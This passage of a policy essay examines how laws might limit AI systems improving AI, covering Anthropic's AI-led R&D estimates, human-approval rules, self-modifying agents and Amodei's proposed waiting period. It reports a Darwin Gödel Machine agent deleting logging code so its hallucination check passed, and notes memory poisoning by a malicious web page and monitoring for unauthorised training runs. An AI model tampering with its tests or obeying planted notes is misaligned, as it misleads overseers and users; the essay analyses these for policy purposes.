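*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic applied the scale to a sample of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages. Anthropic sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. It then used Claude to examine how people and AI had divided the work, and a separate Claude model to assign the ratings.

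By this measure Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. If a law limited AI's share of the work, Anthropic's share could be over 90%, 26% or zero, depending on which level the law counted. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that people are still involved, so "leads" does not mean Claude can build its successor independently.

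The rise from 1% to 26% may also overstate how much the work changed. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved many of them over the boundary. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and the difference between close direction and supervision isn't always visible in a Slack conversation.

Anthropic's use of its own models as raters is a bigger problem for a law than for a voluntary report. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A company with nothing to lose from the result might still publish a roughly honest number. But if the law required it to stop at 30%, it would have a reason to choose a lenient rater, and a regulator would need the underlying records to check the number.

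Even an honest rater has to decide what counts as one task. Suppose a company does four tasks and AI leads one of them, so AI's share is 25%. If the company divides that task into five smaller ones, AI leads five tasks out of eight, or 63%, though nobody has changed how they work. The same problem arises with AI graders, because grading is almost fully autonomous if it counts as its own task, but is only one automated part of a larger task if it counts as part of "design the training environment".

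Weighting tasks by hours or cost would reduce this problem but would not show which tasks matter most. Epoch AI also accepts that AI might eventually make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, in which case a list of human tasks would miss the change.

A token sign-off would not exempt a company from a limit on AI-led work, because level 4 already includes a person approving the output. It might exempt the company from a ban on level 5, depending on the definition. Epoch AI's level 5 allows "little" human involvement, while Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's level 5 as having no human in the loop. If an agent does everything and an employee glances at the result before clicking "approve", the work could be level 5 under Epoch AI's definition but only level 4 under Anthropic's.

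### The size of the speed-up

A legislator who worries mainly about the pace of progress might prefer to limit the speed-up directly. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government, Clymer and colleagues proposed two thresholds that come close to doing this, each with two recommendations.

A developer reaches Threshold One when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". It has crossed the threshold if giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than dismissing half of its software engineers and researchers would.

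If AI simply multiplies each researcher's output, this happens when the multiplier passes two. By Kwa's estimate, Anthropic may already have passed that point, though in the growth model overall progress would have sped up by less.

Clymer and colleagues say that by the time a developer reaches Threshold One, its staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its systems and why it believes they are safe. They say the developer should also have tools that detect agents seriously misusing its computers, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

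Threshold Two concerns catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. An AI crosses it if it could improve itself or another system to that level within about a year, using less than a hundred times the computing power that leading developers use for training and no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. That is a generous reading of "little compute" in the definition, and probably only a large company or a government could supply an amount near the limit.

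Before this threshold, Clymer and colleagues want developers to quickly report emerging catastrophic risks to their home governments, including risks from models they use only internally. They also want security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers and the AI itself from taking the software. They add that AI may never cross Threshold Two if software alone cannot produce cheap and rapid improvement.

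Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds are deadlines for having safeguards ready, and neither would require a company to stop. Most of the safety practices they recommend need more than two years of preparation. Turning Threshold One into a prohibition would be difficult, because testing it directly would mean dismissing half of a company's researchers, which no company will do. The company would have to estimate the result from signs that Clymer and colleagues suggest, such as the amount of code agents write, the length of the tasks they can do and how useful staff say they are.

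Even privileged access may not show whether a company's research counts as prohibited self-improvement. METR said that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public report, to avoid helping competitors. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, despite the company's lower estimate in August. A prosecutor would have trouble proving a violation when experts disagree about whether a company has crossed such a threshold.

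A simpler measurement might help. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing developers by how well their models predict text held back from training. Lower scores on this measure, called log-perplexity, are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8.

The number is easier to calculate than a hypothetical loss of productivity, but Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only the first stage of training and is hard to compare between companies that prepare their text differently. By this measure, OpenAI made little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the improvement came from later stages of training. The number also doesn't separate progress caused by AI from progress caused by buying more chips.

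Even if a regulator could measure the speed-up perfectly, a company that had gone too far would not know which of the eight activities it had to give up. A speed limit would also miss slow autonomous research. The AI in Conitzer's test, for example, made its own research decisions but had no effect on the pace of the field. That omission might be acceptable if speed is the only concern, but an unattended system can pass on flaws to its successor even if it works slowly. A sign-off makes no difference here either, except that a real review might slow the work down.

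### When a person approves without understanding

The remaining definition depends on whether people take part. The Beijing red line of 2024 ruled out AI that improves itself or other AI "without explicit human approval and assistance", and Bengio's proposed ban on fully autonomous self-improvement uses a similar idea. Such a rule is easy to explain and leaves ordinary research alone. But a company can run seven of the eight cases as fast as it likes, and can make the eighth permissible by having an employee click a button. Requiring "assistance" as well adds little, since writing one sentence of instructions counts as assistance.

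The rule may also apply too late. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised a risk report by Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude has produced more code. Reviewers with eight times as much code to check must work much longer, spend much less time on each line, or let AI do some of the checking. The last two can leave the approval procedure unchanged on paper while people learn less about what they approve.

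Nobody could approve each action separately. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that the company's monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Checking each decision for one second would have taken about 1,700 people working full time. The software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour and is separate from research approval, but a law that required a person to approve every step would require human review of a similar number of decisions.

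Approving every step may not be the best way to supervise an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users of the company's coding agent let it act without asking more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more. An expert who steps in at the right moment may have better control than a beginner who approves every action, even though the beginner would score higher on a count of approvals.

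Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria for meaningful human approval are unclear, but their first recommendation suggests a better test. They want developers to understand the safety-critical details of how they build and test their systems, not just keep those details on file. A regulator could interview the person who signed the approval and ask what data went into the model, who or what graded its answers, and what result would have made them refuse. Someone who had approved the work without reviewing it would struggle to answer.

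That kind of review is feasible only if the law requires it at a few important points, such as the start of a large training run and the moment a company first lets a new model work on its successors. Anthropic had only two new models between August and October, so its reviewers could have spent weeks on each. Under such a law, a hyperparameter search or a batch of AI-written data would need no separate permission, but the people approving the next model would have to know how the search or data had affected it.

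This is probably the most workable form of the human-approval rule, though it would allow a great deal of automated research between reviews. It also depends on where the reviewers get their information. If agents ran the experiments, selected the results and wrote the summary, a reviewer could fully understand the summary and still be misled into approving the model. Clymer and colleagues would let developers rely on AI to assess safety evidence only if the developers had a compelling reason to trust the AI. That will be hard to show if a developer's staff can no longer check the evidence themselves.

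## Systems that keep learning or rewrite their own software

Approving a model before a large training run, or before it starts work on its successors, controls the system only if it stays roughly the same between those approvals. Developers once froze a model's weights before release, so they could assume it would. But a running agent can change through continual learning, which alters its weights; persistent memory, which adds to the notes it reads in later sessions; and scaffold rewriting, which alters the software around the model. A ban on "self-modifying" AI could cover all three, although a person can quickly read a note but can't read a change to the weights.

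### Learning that changes the weights

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own training material. Their method, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads something new and writes a "self-edit", which is a set of training examples, training settings, or both. Ordinary training software then uses the self-edit to update the model's weights. In the outer loop, the researchers test the updated model and train the model to favor the kinds of self-edit that led to good results.

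In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, read a passage, wrote statements that followed from it, trained on those statements, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. Before this training, it answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone barely helped (33.5%), while training on its own statements raised its score to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it scored when trained on statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

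In the other experiment, the model had to choose how to train itself on a few examples of each visual puzzle. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the outer loop. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts at each, so the model succeeded 29 times out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also picked puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people.

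A person can read the self-edit but can't tell from it what else the training changed. Undoing the training is easy if the developer kept a copy of the old weights. Removing one update from a long series is much harder, because every update adjusts the same weights. As SEAL's model learned one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. An update that can make a model forget a fact could also weaken a trained refusal, and a safety test run before the update wouldn't detect that.

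The model's control over the process has changed little. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit broadly enough to include changes to the scaffold, but in its experiments, as in SEAL, the model chooses only training data and settings. People still choose the task and the method of updating. SEAL is also slow to train because judging each self-edit requires training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds even at this small scale.

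### Notes that change later behaviour

Memory is much simpler, and companies already sell it. Anthropic's memory tool, for example, gives Claude a directory where it can create, read, edit and delete files. The files stay on the customer's own storage after a session ends. A coding agent might discover that a company's tests run only with a particular setting, write that down, and avoid an hour of failed attempts the next day, even though its weights haven't changed.

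Anyone with access to the directory can read such a note and delete it. Reviewing the notes gets harder once an agent has collected thousands of lines, and the effect of each line depends on how the model uses it. A malicious web page could also trick the agent into saving an instruction that it follows weeks later. Testers who examined the agent with an empty directory would miss both the useful and the harmful habits.

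The SEAL experiments give some idea of how far notes can replace learning. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could understand when given them, so an agent with the passages in its notes could look up many of the answers without training. Notes were not enough for the puzzles. The model solved none of them when it only saw worked examples in its prompt, but it solved most of them when its weights were changed. This model was tiny, and larger models learn far more from examples in a prompt. Even so, notes mainly help a model use abilities it already has, while training can also give it new ones.

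### An agent that rewrites its scaffold

The "Gödel machine", an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

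1. The software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It writes the improvement into a copy of its code.
4. The software tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have thought of many of the improvements, such as replacing a single piece of text instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, never changed. Because that model is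 now old and the scores are modest by current standards, the gains matter more than the final scores.

When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every change, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that better coding agents were also better at improving coding agents. But the frozen model limited how far the agents could improve, and the best one only matched good open-source agents designed by people.

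The new scaffold also improved the performance of models that weren't used to develop it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the new one. A regulator who had tested the model only in the original scaffold would have badly underestimated what it could do in the new one, even though its weights had not changed. An approval should therefore name the scaffold as well as the model, and lapse if the scaffold changes substantially.

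Scaffold changes are ordinary code, so engineers can read them, and the archive lets them return to any earlier version. This helped when one agent tampered with its own evaluation. Zhang and colleagues had asked the system to fix a fault in which the model's text reported tool use that had not happened. Their scoring software inserted markers whenever a tool ran and checked the model's text for fake copies of them. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the scoring software could no longer detect the fault, which was still there.

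This cheating occurred even though the researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they report that it was more common when they did not hide them. They could identify the trick because they could inspect the modified code and find the deleted line. An update to the weights that taught a model the same trick would not have left a deleted line in the code.

In later systems, people fix less of the process in advance. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 paper by Zhang and others, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how good its descendants are likely to be,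 and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. Live-SWE-Agent is the hardest to regulate, because no one can test the new scaffold before the agent uses it.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own models

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built by Google DeepMind, has made the models it depends on cheaper to train, though it doesn't rewrite itself while it runs. It uses the same kind of search as PolicySmith, the system that found new caching rules. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator, a program that scores the results.

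Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system made an important routine in training Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a case of AI speeding up the production of its own successors.

But this loop is very weak. The two figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Google would need about 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. The time saved for engineers may matter more, since work on such routines now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

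The method has since become routine engineering. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a core component of the company's infrastructure and says engineers regularly use it to design the next generation of Google's AI chips. It also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, but it gives no new figure for Gemini. The system has been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

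### What a ban on self-modification would cover

The table applies a literal ban, under which no AI system may change its own weights, memory or scaffold.

| System | What changes | Can a person read the change? | Can a person reverse it? | Does the literal ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Weights | Only the training text, not its full effect | Yes for a whole version, hardly for a single lesson | Yes |
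| Anthropic's memory tool | Notes | Yes, until there are too many | Yes | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Yes | Yes, from the archive | Probably |
| AlphaEvolve | Training code and chip designs for later models | Yes | Yes for code, no for chips already made | No |

The ban is meant to prevent runaway improvement, but it would forbid an assistant from remembering a customer's preferences while permitting AlphaEvolve, the only one of the four systems that helps train frontier models. It may not even cover the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each agent in that system edits a copy of its code and leaves the original in the archive, so a lawyer could argue that no agent ever modifies itself.

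ControlAI's proposed ban on AI improving AI would cover SEAL, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve. Bengio's narrower proposed ban would probably cover none of them, because people chose the tasks and tests for all three.

A notes file that improves an agent's later performance counts as self-modification if the term means any lasting change a system makes to its own behaviour. But a ban that broad would outlaw a common product feature for little gain in safety. Exempting all notes would also be a mistake, since a note can contain a script that the agent runs, or instructions so detailed that they work like a program. A sensible exemption would cover notes that the agent only reads as text and that can't give it new tools, wider permissions or access to its own tests. Testers should still examine the agent with a realistic set of accumulated notes.

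### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have already had to deal with software that changes after approval. In the United States, a company that sells an AI system for reading medical scans needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a significant change may require another submission. This is awkward for software that could improve with every new batch of scans, so the FDA lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without applying again. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and has since issued a new version, which *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates to 18 August 2025.

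The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a three-part plan that describes the changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, and that the maker needs a new submission for any change that is not in the plan or fails its acceptance criteria. The guidance is not binding, but it rests on a statute that allows such plans. The plans can cover both automatic and manual updates, according to the National Law Review.

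Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. The company might state in its plan that it will retrain the software every three months on images from the same types of scanner. It would fix the test in advance, using scans kept out of training and setting a minimum share of strokes that the software must catch in every age group. A version that passed could go straight to hospitals, but one that also measured tumours would need a new submission however well it performed, because the plan doesn't cover tumours.

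The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Under *Article 43*, such a system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

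The FDA reviews the plan before authorising the product, whereas the EU lets providers of most kinds of high-risk system, including hiring software, assess their own systems. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a provider can also gain room for later changes by defining the first assessment broadly. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, postponed the EU's high-risk requirements to late 2027 or 2028.

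Schnurr says new tools, agent scaffolds and revised prompts could be substantial changes, even if the model stays the same. That fits the results of the Darwin Gödel Machine. He also describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. If the first system's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, the second may start to perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Agents that read one another's notes could have the same problem.

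### How far change plans suit general-purpose agents

A stroke detector has one purpose, so its maker can define and measure improvement, but a general-purpose agent has no defined list of tasks. Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial assessment that a regulator could compare later versions with, and that an agent might start doing high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. A plan for such an agent would have to limit the kinds of change instead of predicting their results. It might allow text notes, permit new tools only from an approved list, and require a full set of dangerous-capability tests before any update to the weights.

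The tests would need more protection than those for medical software, which can't tamper with its own tests as the agent in the hallucination experiment could. The developer would have to keep the scoring code and logs where the agent can't alter them. An outside body should hold some of the tests, since the developer also gains from a good score.

Gradual change is another difficulty. If each new version may perform up to 1% worse on a safety test than the one before it, the score could fall by 39% over 50 updates without a single violation. The developer should therefore compare every version with the original as well. Even that might miss an apparently harmless change that makes a later, more dangerous one possible. The ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent, for example, included two that scored worse than their parents.

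Notes make every customer's agent slightly different, and no developer could run a full set of tests on each one. A developer could test a sample, including agents with unusually long histories, and erase the notes of any that failed. For agents that rewrite their tools during a task, a plan could only restrict what any tool can reach, for example by blocking network access.

Change plans are thus a good replacement for a ban on self-modification in products with a settled purpose, and a partial one for agents. As the law stands, they would do little about self-improvement inside AI companies. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, and the Act does not list AI research as a high-risk use. A frontier company could therefore run its own version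 of the Darwin Gödel Machine on an unreleased model without filing a change plan.

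## Company plans to automate AI research, and waiting periods as an alternative to a ban

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already use AI to build better AI, and OpenAI has set a date by which it hopes to automate much of this research. OpenAI and Anthropic also say that fully autonomous self-improvement would be too dangerous to attempt now. A ban could therefore stop most of what these companies do or almost none of it, depending on how broadly a legislature writes it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a compulsory delay before a new model may help build the next one, a milder measure than a ban.

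### What the companies say they are building

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He called these goals the "core thrust" of the company's research programme.

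OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company describes the 2028 system more loosely, as an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance AI and the methods for keeping it aligned with human intentions. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

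Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) summarises figures that the company also published. Agents now contribute 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours OpenAI's research staff work, whereas in June they still contributed less than the staff did. By mid-August the median researcher with coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The agents mostly wrote code and ran experiments, and rarely did high-level planning. These figures measure effort, and OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less.

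OpenAI intends to automate more than the work of interns. Its Recursive Self-Improvement team aims to build AI that will "accelerate and ultimately conduct high-quality research", according to the job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*.

Google has given less detail. Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities on 29 November. Neither remark makes clear whether Google means routine engineering of the kind AlphaEvolve does or AI that leads the research.

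Anthropic has published the most about its own use of AI, including the estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research. But its use of the term "recursive self-improvement" has shifted. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and the company wrote that "we are not there yet". Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry and should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". By November he described it as a spectrum and called only the far end "full RSI". A statute that used the term without defining it could apply to nothing that exists yet or to everyday work at every frontier company.

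### Where a ban would collide with these plans

In September, OpenAI said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI unless they can do so safely and keep meaningful human control, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Amar Ujala's *एआई खुद अपनी अगली पीढ़ी बनाएगा तो कौन रोकेगा?* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that people could otherwise lose practical control of AI development and be unable to oversee research they don't fully understand. The company had also admitted that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", according to Fortune (2026).

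Amodei's wording is stronger. He called full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", Freedom Bunker reports.

The table compares the companies' plans with two of the proposed bans and with Amodei's waiting period.

| Activity | ControlAI's ban on AI improving AI | Bengio's ban on fully autonomous RSI | Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern helps to build later models | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed after the wait |
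| Claude writes code for training later Claude models | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed after the wait |
| OpenAI's automated researcher works under human supervision (planned for 2028) | Forbidden | Allowed, if the supervision is real | Allowed after the wait |
| A model builds its successor with nobody involved | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed after the wait, unless another rule forbids it |

ControlAI's ban would require OpenAI to stop using its agents to develop models and to give up its 2028 goal. Anthropic would have to go back to writing its training code largely by hand. Bengio's ban would allow even the 2028 goal.

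OpenAI's plans could still conflict with the narrow ban in two ways. First, if a supervisor merely signed off the 2028 researcher's work, OpenAI could call that human supervision, while a regulator could reasonably call it full autonomy. Second, OpenAI opposes fully autonomous RSI only until it can be done safely, so a permanent ban would block the company if it ever decided that it had made RSI safe. If the ban lasted only until the method was safe, the government would make that decision instead of OpenAI.

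OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's goals. It calls for international standards for measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement and for human oversight of automated research, and for laws requiring AI companies to disclose such progress. But it stresses that the standards would not automatically create licences or approval requirements.

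### How the waiting period works

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Amodei wants to slow development instead, and outlines a five-part US law. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. The government could hold back models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement, and he suggests the waiting period for this purpose.

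Under Amodei's proposal, a developer that finished training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the loop of models improving later models from running out of control and give people time to study the new model. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

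Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter waiting period. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes its commitment not to use any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training. Amodei calls this an experiment. He said Anthropic may lengthen the period, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Constantin reports that the commitment came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

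The rule only bars a new model from capabilities research during the waiting period. The company could still use the model for safety research, and the waiting period itself wouldn't stop the company from selling it. The company could also keep using older models for capabilities research.

This narrowness makes the rule easier to apply than a limit on AI's share of the work or on the speed-up it causes, since nobody has to estimate either. An inspector would need to know when training ended, who had used the model since then, and for what. But the proposal doesn't define the baseline a model must significantly exceed in capability. If the baseline is the company's previous model, a series of small upgrades might never trigger a wait. Developers also train a model in several stages, so the law would have to specify which stage starts the waiting period.

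### A worked example

Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model with help from its best current one. Each new model is more helpful, so every cycle is 20% shorter than the last, while the company's staff and chips stay the same. With no waiting period, the first six cycles take 120, 96, 77, 61, 49 and 39 days, a total of 443 days. If this pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many cycles would fit into 600 days.

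Now add a wait of W days and assume that all work on the next model stops until it ends. Cycle number n then takes

W + 120 × 0.8^(n−1) days

The second term shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't, so no cycle can be shorter than the wait. With a 75-day wait, the sixth cycle takes 114 days instead of 39.

A real company would keep using its older models during each wait. Suppose the newest one available does the research at its own slower pace. In the first cycle, that older model would need 150 days to do what the new model could do in 120. During a 75-day wait it would complete half the work, which would have taken the new model 60 days, so the wait delays the company by only 15 days.

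| Days needed | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle, if work stops during the wait | 120 | 134 | 195 |
| Sixth cycle, if work stops during the wait | 39 | 53 | 114 |
| All six cycles, if work stops during the wait | 443 | 527 | 893 |
| First cycle, if older models keep working | 120 | 123 | 135 |
| Sixth cycle, if older models keep working | 39 | 42 | 52 |
| All six cycles, if older models keep working | 443 | 460 | 528 |

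Using older models also allows cycles shorter than the waiting period. With a 75-day wait, the fifth cycle takes 61 days and the sixth 52, because the company finishes each of these models before the previous one is free to help. A model still can't contribute to any later model until 75 days after its own training ends, so the rule has more effect when development is fast. It lengthens the first cycle by an eighth and the sixth by about a third.

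A more detailed model gives delays of a similar size. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from very wide ranges. Lifland also assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait would apply to every small improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous.

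Lifland expects even less from another step that Anthropic announced at the same time. The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In his model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

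A 60-day waiting period is useful only if someone can examine the new model in that time. At the pace of METR's review of Anthropic's July models, even a 90-day wait could end before outside reviewers reached a conclusion. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the wait's initial length.

### Objections that the wait is too weak

Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, replied to Amodei that "laws are better" than blog posts and that AI too powerful for people to control must be banned. Common Dreams also quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, who thinks the proposed waiting periods would still let AI advance too fast. He said the policies would let companies get "dangerously close to the line" and that nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

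Häggström calculated how long Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay an AI that nobody can stop. If six more generations of Claude lead to such an AI, the six waits add up to 84 days, on the generous assumption that no progress happens during them. In the example above, where older models keep working, the delay is only about 17 days. He also thinks a company that might be about to destroy the world should adopt the longer wait whatever its competitors do.

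Another weakness is that a waiting period alone doesn't forbid full RSI, even though Amodei presents the speed limit as a way to prevent it. Once the 90 days were over, a company could let the model build its successor with nobody involved. A legislature that wanted to rule this out would also need Bengio's ban. The two rules would work well together, because the ban would keep people in the process and the wait would give them some time to understand the new model.

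Some critics doubt that Anthropic will support such a law when it matters. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the essay but pointed out that Anthropic has so far backed only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, that bill would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says he will make his five principles a top priority and that states should remain free to adopt stronger rules.

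### Objections to the regulator's power

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. Freedom Bunker reports his objection that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also fears that established companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep competitors out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside auditors and evaluators would come from a network with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

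These objections apply more strongly to other parts of Amodei's plan. An agency that could block a model for "unacceptable risk" would have a great deal of discretion, as would the evaluators who advised it. Nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two of Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, fear that case-by-case approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A fixed wait applies whatever the tests find, which leaves much less room for favouritism or careless approval, although officials would still decide which models had to wait and when to extend the period.

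The wait also would not obviously protect the leading companies. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier for the whole industry, as Anthropic's own rule seems to, the leader would have to wait, while a company just behind it and small companies far from the frontier would not. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's estimates, which is some evidence against Hot Air's claim about the evaluators' independence, but a law should still require evaluators to disclose their funding and personal ties.

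### What happens if rivals don't wait

A company that waits alone may fall behind. Amodei says that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so waiting 14 days is a modest sacrifice for Anthropic, while waiting 90 days after every major model could make it lose the lead. By 18 November, Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks and showed no sign of slowing down. Voluntary rules can also be hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic waits the full 14 days, and that the company itself decides which work is capabilities research and which is exempt safety work.

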